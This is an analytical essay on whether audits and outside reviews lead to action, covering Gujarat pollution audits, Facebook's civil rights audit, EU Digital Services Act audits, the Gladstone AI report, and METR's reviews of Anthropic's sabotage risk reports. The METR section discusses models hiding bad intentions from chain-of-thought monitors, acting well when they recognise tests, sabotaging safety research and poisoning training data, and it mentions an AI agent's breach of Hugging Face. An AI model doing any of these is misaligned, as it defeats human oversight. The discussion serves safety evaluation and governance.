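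Better audits seem to have worked where extra inspections did not, which is a little puzzling because neither singled out the dirtiest plants. One possible reason is that the board had poor information about pollution, so an honest audit could reveal that a plant was polluting much more than the board had thought. The audits' effect on pollution is also uncertain enough that the two results may be more similar than they look.

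### What would work for an uncertain hazard

The audit reforms were introduced together, and the experiment was too small to test each one separately. But the pollution that auditors reported under the new system, which had been falling during 2009, jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. That suggests the bonuses made auditors more accurate, although something else may have changed at the same time.

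Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take money from the plant for a good report. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the readings. A government that copied only the central pool might therefore be disappointed. The experiment lasted just two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors.

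All this worked on pollutants that people could measure. If two people test the same pipe ten days apart and one always reports lower readings, there is good reason to suspect that person. The geologist who studied the hill near Oso in 1999 had no basis for estimating how often it would slide. A second geologist could have checked his reasoning but could not have measured the true probability. If they had disagreed, as engineers did over the landslide zones in Tauranga, both could still have been honest. Paying assessors for accuracy is much harder when hazards are rare, because it may take decades to learn who was right.

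The pollution standard was also fixed in advance. Snohomish County had no comparable rule for how likely a landslide had to be before it should buy people's homes, so people could have argued about what to do even with an accurate estimate. Gujarat's board could shut a plant down, whereas the Army Corps of Engineers, which received the Oso study, had no power over who lived below the hill. Legislators cannot make a rare event measurable, but they can set a threshold for action or give a regulator more power.

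Random assignment and a fixed fee from a central pool do not depend on measurement, so governments could try both for hazard studies or for outside evaluations of AI developers. They may matter more there, since an assessor who wants to please the client is less likely to be caught. But the Gujarat auditors knew that someone might repeat their readings, and the experiment doesn't show how honest they would have been without that check.

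## Audits of social media platforms, voluntary and compulsory

Facebook chose and paid the team that audited its record on civil rights, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. No law required the audit, and Facebook was free to ignore the results. Its owner, Meta, has since also undergone compulsory audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to be audited every year and to publish an answer to each recommendation.

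### Facebook's civil rights audit

In May 2018 Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead the audit. Civil rights groups and some members of Congress had pressed for it, according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Facebook’s Civil Rights Audit* (2020). Murphy worked with lawyers from Relman, Dane & Colfax and interviewed more than 90 civil rights organisations in the first six months. The team published three reports, the last in July 2020. It covered elections and the US census, content moderation, advertising, algorithmic bias, privacy, diversity within the company and who at Facebook was accountable for civil rights.

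The auditors credited Facebook with some progress but thought several recent decisions were serious setbacks. They criticised it for leaving up controversial posts by President Donald Trump. In a passage quoted by the campaign group Media Matters, they called the company "far too reluctant to adopt strong rules to limit misinformation and voter suppression". They recommended that Facebook build civil rights expertise into every part of the company, interpret its rules on voter suppression more strictly and do more about algorithmic bias.

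None of this was binding, and PBS's *Facebook civil rights audit finds serious setbacks marred progress* noted that there was no formal system for holding Facebook to it. Rashad Robinson, a leader of an advertising boycott that more than 900 companies had joined, said in AP's *Facebook civil rights audit*, "What we get is recommendations that they end up not implementing."

The company reported doing much better than that. It created a civil rights team in October 2020 and hired Roy Austin, a vice president and deputy general counsel, to run it. *Following Through on Meta's Civil Rights Audit Progress* (Austin, 2021) introduced the first of two counts of what had happened to the audit's 117 recommendations and action items.

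| | November 2021 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 65 | 97, including ongoing work |
| In progress | 42, including ongoing work | 11 |
| Under evaluation | 6 | 3 |
| Declined | 2 | 6 |

The 2021 figures come from Meta (2021) and Engadget's *Meta is still working on changes recommended in civil rights audit*, and the later ones come from Meta (2023). The 2021 figures add up to 115, perhaps because some of the six areas under evaluation contained more than one item.

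The share of recommendations Meta implemented seems to have risen from 56% to 83% in 16 months. But Meta grouped ongoing work with unfinished items in 2021 and with finished ones in 2023, so some of the increase may come from relabelling. The ongoing work included consulting outside experts on bias in AI, which Meta could continue for years without changing a product. Meta produced both counts itself, whereas GAO checks agencies' claims.

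Counting the unresolved items also understates their importance. Engadget noted that the ones Meta had declined or was still evaluating in 2021 included some of the most contentious, and that the company had not committed to some changes on algorithmic bias. GAO's priority recommendations show a similar pattern.

Austin had a senior title, a team and a public list to work through, so responsibility for these recommendations was clearer than for most of the warnings about Oso or New Orleans. That probably helped keep the work going after the boycott faded from the news. It is less clear whether he had enough authority. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021) urged Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, to "fully empower" Austin and give his team the resources it needed. Austin announced his departure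 in January 2025, on the day Meta ended its diversity programmes. He wrote in his farewell post, cited in The Verge's *Meta's head of civil rights is leaving*, that members of his team would continue their work in different parts of the company. Meta had created Austin's position voluntarily, so it was free to let the position lapse.

### How the compulsory audits work

Outsiders have long doubted the figures that platforms publish about their own conduct. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes sustained calls for a way to verify them. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act is the EU's attempt to provide one. The process has five steps and applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

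1. At least once a year, the platform hires and pays an independent auditor to assess whether it has met its obligations under the Act. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data.
2. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". As *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the law, any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations for achieving compliance and a timeframe.
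3. Within a month of receiving recommendations, the platform must adopt an implementation report. It has to justify any refusal there and describe any alternative measures it has taken.
4. The platform sends both reports to the European Commission and its national regulator. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information.
5. The Commission can investigate, accept binding commitments or impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. It can add periodic penalties if the company still does not comply.

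Step 3 does not oblige the platform to follow the advice. A platform that refuses must still comply with the underlying obligation, but the Commission uses its own findings to decide whether the platform has complied.

Nobody has to verify a platform's implementation report when it comes out. The accountancy firm BDO, which audited X, did not examine X's implementation report (BDO, 2025). The first scheduled check is the next annual audit, which a different auditor may carry out.

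### Three rounds of opinions

The first reports appeared in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accountancy firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) produced 17 of the 19 audits, and many of these firms already did other work for the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

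Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* and KPMG (2026) give the results of the first two rounds of audits. An auditor gives a separate opinion on each obligation, so one report can contain dozens of opinions.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services due an audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services whose audits had appeared by December | 19 | 21 |
| Services with negative opinions | 18 | 19 |
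| Share of opinions that were positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The count of 19 for 2025 must include X, because Compact names the only two exceptions among the 21 and X is not one of them. But X's reply to its 2025 audit lists no negative opinion, so the correct count may be 18.

KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, describes the change as a steady improvement. Some of the improvement may well be real. But the three shares add up to 100% in both years, so they evidently leave out obligations on which the auditor declined to give an opinion. If an auditor gives a negative opinion one year and no opinion the next, as happened at X, the negative share falls even if the platform has changed nothing. The second year also includes four services that the first did not.

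There is no total yet for the 2026 round because some platforms had not published their reports by 1 December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes some of the harsher opinions. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify users' ages across the site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe alternatives. FTI rejected that argument. AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, rated the risk of fraud on its platform as "very low". FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and counterfeit goods were effective enough.

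Other platforms' replies were less confrontational. After its first audit, Meta (2024) reported that it had already dealt with two of five findings. Facebook Dating had not let people opt out of recommendations based on their activity, and Meta's ad library had a gap. Meta fixed the first problem in February 2024 and the second in April, months before the audit reports came out. The fixes are therefore weak evidence that Meta acted on recommendations, though the prospect of an audit may have led it to make them sooner. The other three findings concerned details missing from Meta's transparency reports, which it promised to add.

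### What happened to the advice to X

FTI audited X between March and August 2024 and was tougher than the other auditors. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) responds to each of FTI's recommendations, and X (2025) does the same for the following year's audit by BDO. Readers can use the two reports to trace individual recommendations.

FTI gave a negative opinion on the transparency report that X has to publish because the report did not break down users' complaints by their basis. X had originally explained that people described their complaints in a free-text box, in too many different ways to categorise. FTI suggested multiple-choice options. X replied that it had stored the information on its own systems all along and would include it in the next transparency report. A year later, the obligation no longer had comments or recommendations. X seems to have provided the breakdown FTI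 wanted by using its stored data rather than multiple-choice options, although X's own replies do not prove that it did.

FTI also recommended processes to ensure that X enforced its rules consistently for every account. It had seen too little evidence that X applied them objectively, and thought that privileges for accounts with many followers or certain checkmarks made uneven treatment unavoidable. X refused, arguing that it had to consider each account's context, that posts by popular accounts could spread further and so needed moderating first, and that paying users were subject to the same rules as everyone else. X thus explained why it might review popular accounts sooner, but not how it would stop them from getting more lenient treatment, and it offered no alternative measure. A year later, this obligation had also dropped off the list.

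X accepted the first recommendation and refused the second, but BDO apparently found no fault on either point. X may have improved its enforcement without mentioning it, or BDO may have judged the same practices by a lower standard. Anyone who measures follow-through by whether a problem reappears in the next audit would count both problems as resolved.

FTI's most serious criticisms concerned systemic risks, such as harm to public debate or fundamental rights, which the Act requires platforms to assess and reduce. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, notes that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give a negative opinion on these obligations. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data. In one instance, X had claimed that a separate assessment existed but could not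 produce it.

X refused to implement this advice too, saying that the Commission was already investigating the same obligations, that their meaning was uncertain and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion on these obligations because of the investigation. Albert thinks X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold an opinion. This is plausible because BDO belongs to an industry group that had advised auditors to do so, but X's motive is hard to establish from outside. Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and other EU auditing rules periodically require it. AliExpress also changed auditors. KPMG withheld its opinion on the marketplace's systemic risks in 2024, and by 2026 AliExpress was using FTI.

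The law made X responsible for answering the advice, and the company did so in writing, so its refusals can't be explained by nobody being responsible. X disagreed with some of the advice and seems to have faced few consequences for refusing it, though the refusals were at least public.

Even when a platform accepts a recommendation, it can be unclear what the platform did. FTI found that X's help pages sent people in a circle when they looked for forms related to the Act, and asked X to fix the forms in every member state's language. X reported that it had corrected the error in August 2024, listed pages in seven languages and wrote that compliance was "immediately observable". The EU has 24 official languages, but FTI may have meant only those in which X already had forms, in which case X had complied fully.

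### Vague duties and missing opinions

Many obligations in the Act use words such as "frequently" or "timely" without defining them. For example, a platform must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but someone has to decide how often counts as frequent. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, complains that auditors mostly left such decisions to the platforms. Under its agreement with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. The YouTube audit that Google published likewise made the company responsible for interpreting the law and setting benchmarks, so such audits may show only that a platform meets its own definitions.

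Facebook's threshold for "frequently" starts at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. BDO checked that X had a process for suspending frequent infringers, but found no occasion in ten months when X had needed it. It is hard to believe that nobody on X repeatedly posted illegal material in that time. Perhaps X sets a very high threshold, or usually treats such posts as breaches of its own rules rather than of the law. BDO gave an opinion of "positive with comments" and made no recommendations.

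Auditors have a reasonable defence. The Act was new and had no settled benchmarks, and the EU's more detailed audit rules refer to benchmarks that the platform supplies. Auditors who invented their own thresholds might also reach different results. Holznagel thinks some disagreement would be useful because it would help clarify what the law requires. He is surely right that an auditor can't assess compliance with a duty without deciding what it means. But it would be better for the Commission to set more of the thresholds, since platforms choose their own auditors.

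In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most platforms compared their practices with them in the 2026 reports. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a more definite standard than the Act's requirement of "appropriate and proportionate measures".

On systemic risks, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. They seldom checked whether it had judged the risks correctly. In at least three first-round audits, the auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but didn't say whether any existing feature should have had one. A platform can implement such advice by rewriting a policy. EY also stated in its YouTube audit that it gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, which is a large omission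 in an audit of a video site.

The missing opinions are more damaging. BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advised auditors in many cases not to judge an obligation that the Commission is investigating. For this reason, auditors gave no opinion in 2024 on the main systemic risk duties of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. The practice continued in the 2026 round, when KPMG declined to assess TikTok's measures to protect minors, among other things, and Deloitte left out seven potential risks at Shein, a Chinese online retailer.

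The auditors say that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. BDO argued that it could not design proper tests without knowing the reasons behind the Commission's proceedings against X. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Both concerns have some merit, but an auditor could state what it had tested and warn that other evidence might exist. FTI gave opinions on X despite the investigation. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that explicitly allows auditors to skip these obligations. Albert reported that the Commission had not formally addressed the question as of December 2025.

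Late and redacted reports make follow-up even harder. The Chinese marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their 2025 audits by December 2025. X published a redacted report on its compliance, and the Commission refused a request for the full version, citing a general presumption against disclosure. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, the EU's ombudsman found that the refusal was maladministration, and the Commission did not follow her recommendation to reconsider.

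### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission had fined three platforms under the Act by the end of July 2026. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising library and its failure to give researchers access to public data. Three months earlier, X's auditor, BDO, had declined to give an opinion on any of these matters. An auditor could have tested the advertising library by searching it, without seeing the Commission's files.

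In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million because the company's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping rather than evidence from its own marketplace. Testers working for the Commission had bought products on Temu, and a very high percentage of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety tests. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, reported that Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision did not reflect its current systems.

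The largest fine so far, €550 million, went to AliExpress that July. The Commission found that the company had overestimated how well it detected and removed illegal products, many of which stayed online for weeks after detection, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*. In its 2024 audit, KPMG had recommended that AliExpress clarify when staff should carry out an extra risk assessment. AliExpress could have followed that advice fully and still left the unsafe toys and counterfeit goods on sale.

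The Commission had opened all three investigations before the first audits were published, so the audits did not prompt them. It may have used audit findings as background later. The fines also encouraged platforms to take the Act more seriously, which could make them more willing to follow their auditors' advice. But the cases depended on the Commission's own tests and evidence, and they are weak evidence that the yearly audits lead to enforcement.

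The Commission has been more demanding about what happens after a fine. In October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan for fixing its risk assessment and gave the company four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). X's plan covers the advertising library and researchers' access to data. X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit of the changes, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X*. X had no obligation to follow FTI's advice when it refused it in 2024, but the European Commission says X "will need to fully implement" any recommendations in this audit.

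## The report on AI risk commissioned by the US State Department

On 11 March 2024, Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs American officials on AI, published *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report paid for by the State Department. It urged the US government to license the training of the most powerful AI models, among many other measures. Congress, other departments and foreign governments would have had to carry out most of these measures. Nobody had to respond to the report, whereas the Digital Services Act requires a platform to answer each of its auditor's recommendations. By late 2026 the US government had adopted milder versions of some of the report's ideas and rejected licensing.

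### Finding a client

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, began briefing the government on AI in 2021. They told TIME (*U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*) that officials at many of their first briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible. Late that year they found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works with other agencies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October 2022, after briefings from Gladstone, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

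The authors spent 13 months on the 247-page plan, which they delivered on 26 February 2024. They talked to more than 200 people, including officials in three countries, security experts and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. According to a disclaimer on the first page, the views were theirs and not those of the department or the government. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that a State Department official repeated this to CNN.

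The plan addressed the danger that people could use advanced AI to carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and the danger that AI systems could become so capable that their developers lost control of them. According to the plan, competition made both more likely, because companies gained immediately from more capable models but not from most spending on safety.

### What the authors proposed

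They grouped their proposals into five "lines of effort", meant to overlap so that no single failure would be disastrous.

1. Within one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to track advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers, create a task force to oversee them and control the supply chain, including chips.
2. Departments would prepare for AI emergencies by training officials, agreeing on warning signs and writing contingency plans.
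3. The government would fund research on AI safety and develop standards.
4. Congress would create a regulator with the power to license AI development, make developers liable for harm under civil and criminal law, and define emergency powers.
5. The US and other governments would write the safeguards into international law, set up an agency to verify compliance and control the supply chain jointly with allies.

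The report's most radical proposal was licensing. Developers would need permission to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and training above a higher amount would be illegal. The regulator would choose both thresholds, but the report included an example. It was based on how long someone starting from scratch would take to match the best existing AI, and its limits were designed to keep that time at 18 months for a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-4.

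*On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a detailed review by a writer on AI policy, puts the threshold for the ban in this example at 10^25 operations, about half of an outside estimate for GPT-4's training (2.1 × 10^25). TIME instead described the example as a limit just above GPT-4. TIME's version would stop the next generation of models, while Mowshowitz's would forbid companies to train models like those already in use.

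The report also recommended that the authorities urgently consider whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

### The state of each proposal in late 2026

| Proposal | Who would have had to act | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
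| Observatory for advanced AI | White House | Adopted in another form: voluntary review of new models |
| Compulsory interim safeguards | White House | Rejected in favour of voluntary ones |
| Warning signs and contingency plans | Several departments | Partly adopted in another form |
| Safety research and standards | Several departments | Partly adopted in another form |
| Regulator with licensing powers | Congress | Rejected by the White House; no law |
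| Civil and criminal liability | Congress | No federal law |
| Emergency powers | Congress | In a bill before a House committee |
| Ban on publishing powerful models' weights | Congress | Rejected in 2025; in dispute again in 2026 |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | White House and Congress | Under debate in Congress |
| Treaty and international agency | State Department and other governments | Neither exists |

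The Biden administration had ten months left when the report came out. Its closest thing to a reply was a statement to CNN in which a White House spokesperson praised the president's existing executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told TIME that the government's policy was to set thresholds for extra monitoring and regulation, not limits above which training is illegal. He thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt such a limit without some outside shock.

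Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as Mondaq notes. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to remove regulatory barriers and promote open models, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. An accompanying order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, encouraged companies to sell complete packages of American AI abroad. This differed greatly from the Gladstone plan's emphasis on limiting the spread of the technology, although a country can sell to allies while refusing to sell to rivals.

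The Action Plan did include some milder measures of the kind Gladstone wanted. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy institute, welcomed its provision for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI threats. The plan also recommended research into how to interpret and control AI systems, though the recommendation did not itself provide funding.

The Trump administration moved closer to controlling AI models in spring 2026, when the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with worrying cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

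In June the administration made its role more formal with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order provides for classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before a model's release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or permits. Mondaq attributes the change in approach to the emergence of new frontier models. Their emergence was arguably the kind of shock Allen had in mind, but the government still did much less than Gladstone had proposed.

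Congress had passed neither licensing nor emergency powers by the end of November 2026. The nearest equivalent to Gladstone's emergency powers is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) links it to an OpenAI agent's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which the company had disclosed two days before two congressmen introduced the bill. Under a more cautious draft bill from Anthropic, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent danger on a very large scale.

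Licensing itself has at least one advocate in Congress. In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring AI companies to have a federal charter and high-risk systems to get approval before release. But she has not yet introduced this framework as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections may help such proposals, though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes any law uncertain.

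The US already restricted exports of AI chips to China when Gladstone recommended tighter controls. By 1 December 2026, members of both parties were pressing for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Who could have acted

The bureau that commissioned the report could decide whether to monitor AI, but it could not create a regulator or make developers liable for harm. What it decided is not publicly known, and the State Department did not respond when TIME asked about the outcome. The bureau may still have got what it needed from the report.

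Many of the other proposals would have been carried out by an observatory, a task force, a regulator and an international agency, none of which existed. The report said that existing offices could take on some of this work. For the interim safeguards, it listed four laws that might give the president enough authority, but acknowledged that they might not apply.

Gladstone AI, which wrote the report, followed up in June 2024 with a guide for Congress on AI and national security and a series of briefings. Beall, who co-wrote the report, had already left the company to start a political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety. The group launched on the day the report came out and wanted a law passed by the end of the year, but Congress did not pass one. The report had no monitor with a mandate to keep checking what happened to its recommendations, as the Baker panel's report on BP did.

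No department had clear responsibility for the Gladstone plan, which is a good explanation for why the government did not formally reply. It is a weaker explanation for why the government did not introduce licensing, because the president and members of Congress later considered government control of AI models directly. The White House said in its June 2026 order that it refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". A department responsible for the plan would have faced the same objection.

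The change of administration hurt the plan's prospects, but it can't explain the lack of progress in the first ten months, when Biden's officials weren't offering to license or ban training either. It mattered more for the interim safeguards, because Trump removed some requirements on developers that Biden's order had imposed and a later government could have tightened. In June 2026, Felt and Pan still described American policy in *Governance of AI* as a patchwork that relied partly on voluntary guidelines, with no unified legal framework.

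### Whether the government was right to refuse

The report's critics had several good arguments. Mowshowitz already shared most of the concerns in the report but thought its interviews would not convince a sceptic. On companies' poor preparation for losing control of AI, the report quoted only three of about 200 people interviewed, and they could have been the most worried. He wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their own company was unprepared. The Telos survey at Texas City had provided that kind of evidence.

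Anonymity made the quotations harder to check. One person at "a well-known AI lab" feared that a particular model could "break democracy" if its developer released it openly, but readers could not identify the speaker or the model. Employees might not have spoken so frankly under their own names, which was a reason to protect them, but the authors could still have published counts of the answers without identifying anyone.

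The authors also asked staff at frontier companies for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and the authors warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. Mowshowitz found the question strange, because even an election result could have such effects. The lack of an obvious AI catastrophe in 2024 is only weak evidence against the estimates, since even the highest implied an 80% chance that no such incident would happen.

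Some commentators questioned the report's neutrality. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* called it strange that Beall's political group launched on the same day as the report. Jeremie Harris replied that the group was entirely independent of Gladstone, and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a stake in the findings. But Gladstone sold briefings to officials, and the report recommended spending more on educating them. This is a reason to examine the proposals more closely, but not to dismiss them. David Bader, a data scientist who reviewed the report in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), saw "a lot of hype" but also many real threats.

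The computing limits drew the most detailed objection. Mowshowitz thought they would drive development abroad and suggested banning training only above 10^27 or 10^28 operations, at least 100 times the figure in the example. A co-author replied that all the numbers were illustrations of how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that any fixed number would soon be outdated. Mowshowitz accepted this but said people would inevitably treat the numbers as proposals. He still preferred the plan to doing nothing, provided other countries joined it.

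Edouard Harris told TIME that the recommendation on open models had been extremely difficult to make and that he and his co-authors had looked hard for alternatives. They made it because anyone with a model's weights could cheaply remove its safeguards, and because a developer cannot take back a release. Allen doubted that an American ban would achieve much, because open developers could move to Europe.

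Events since then give his doubt some support, although the competition came from China. The Information reported that by June 2026 the leading open models were Chinese. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the US is losing ground to China because it fears open models, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues for openness by citing how much of the internet runs on open-source software. But Mowshowitz argued in 2024 that China got almost all its AI abilities from the US, partly through open models. If he was right, an early American ban might have slowed Chinese developers too. The question was open again by July 2026, when Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, warned that the government might ban or delay the strongest open models.

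These objections are much stronger against licensing and a ban on open models than against the cheaper proposals. Contingency plans and training for officials would be useful even if the interviews were unrepresentative and the thresholds too low, and Mowshowitz had few objections to them. The executive branch also had the power to carry them out. If officials had good reasons for leaving any of them undone, they did not publish those reasons in a reply to the report.

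## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published three reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Unlike the State Department bureau that commissioned the Gladstone report, Anthropic had the power to act on the advice it received. Its staff answered METR's questions and revised their arguments in response, in one case within a week. Changes to how the company trains, tests and monitors its models took longer, and it is harder to tell whether METR's advice led to them.

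The first two reviews concern sabotage, which here means a model acting on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It might skew safety research, for example, or tamper with the training data of future models. The third review concerns models that could automate scientific research. METR agreed each time that the risk was low. (It has also assessed Anthropic alongside Google, Meta and OpenAI, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).)

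METR rated its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change Anthropic's main conclusion. A significant issue cast real doubt on a claim supporting that conclusion but did not overturn the conclusion. A critical issue would probably have affected the conclusion, but METR raised none.

| Review | Before Anthropic's revisions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
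| March 2026: sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| May 2026: automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

METR gave the October totals, and the others are counts of the items on its lists. Some of the 12 issues left in October were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone. Only the last row assumes two corrections that METR expected but had not yet seen.

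### A second question about training

Anthropic released its first report on sabotage risk on 28 October 2025, along with a review by METR and another by Anthropic staff. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as practice for duties that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. METR had been working from a draft since 20 August.

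Claude can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and people or automated monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. This helps only if the model writes its reasoning honestly. If developers penalise a model in training whenever it writes that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. Researchers call such penalties training pressure on the chain of thought.

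According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. Anthropic first indicated that training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the safety document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic later published information on how it had dealt with such pressure in three of its models.

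METR uncovered this error by asking a second question, not by inspecting the training itself. The staff who gave the first answer probably didn't know it was wrong, since a company trying to hide the pressure would be unlikely to report it when asked for details. An outside reviewer can therefore be useful even when the company is honest, because the company may not have checked its beliefs about its own work.

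The correction also weakened one of Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that keeping quiet about a bad goal might not be a complex task, especially for a model that had learned in training not to mention it. This was one of three significant issues left in the final review. Another was that Opus 4 might recognise a test and behave well without writing anything about the test. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR still considered the risk low, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

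Anthropic also followed METR's advice on redactions. It had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR asked it to summarise what it had left out. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic (2025) confirmed that it edited the report in response to the reviews.

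These were all changes to the text. METR had also proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the reasoning of future models. Anthropic suggested steps in that direction, which METR called promising, but suggesting steps is closer to accepting the proposal than to acting on it.

### What Anthropic could fix by rewriting

Anthropic (2026) published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. METR began its review the following day, asked about more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

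One significant issue was where dangerous goals might come from. Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and METR replied that such goals could also arise at other stages. The second was that Anthropic should describe the abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in testable claims. In several of the minor issues, METR asked Anthropic to explain its reasoning. For example, Anthropic had asserted that poisoned data would struggle to compete with ordinary training data, which METR did not find obvious.

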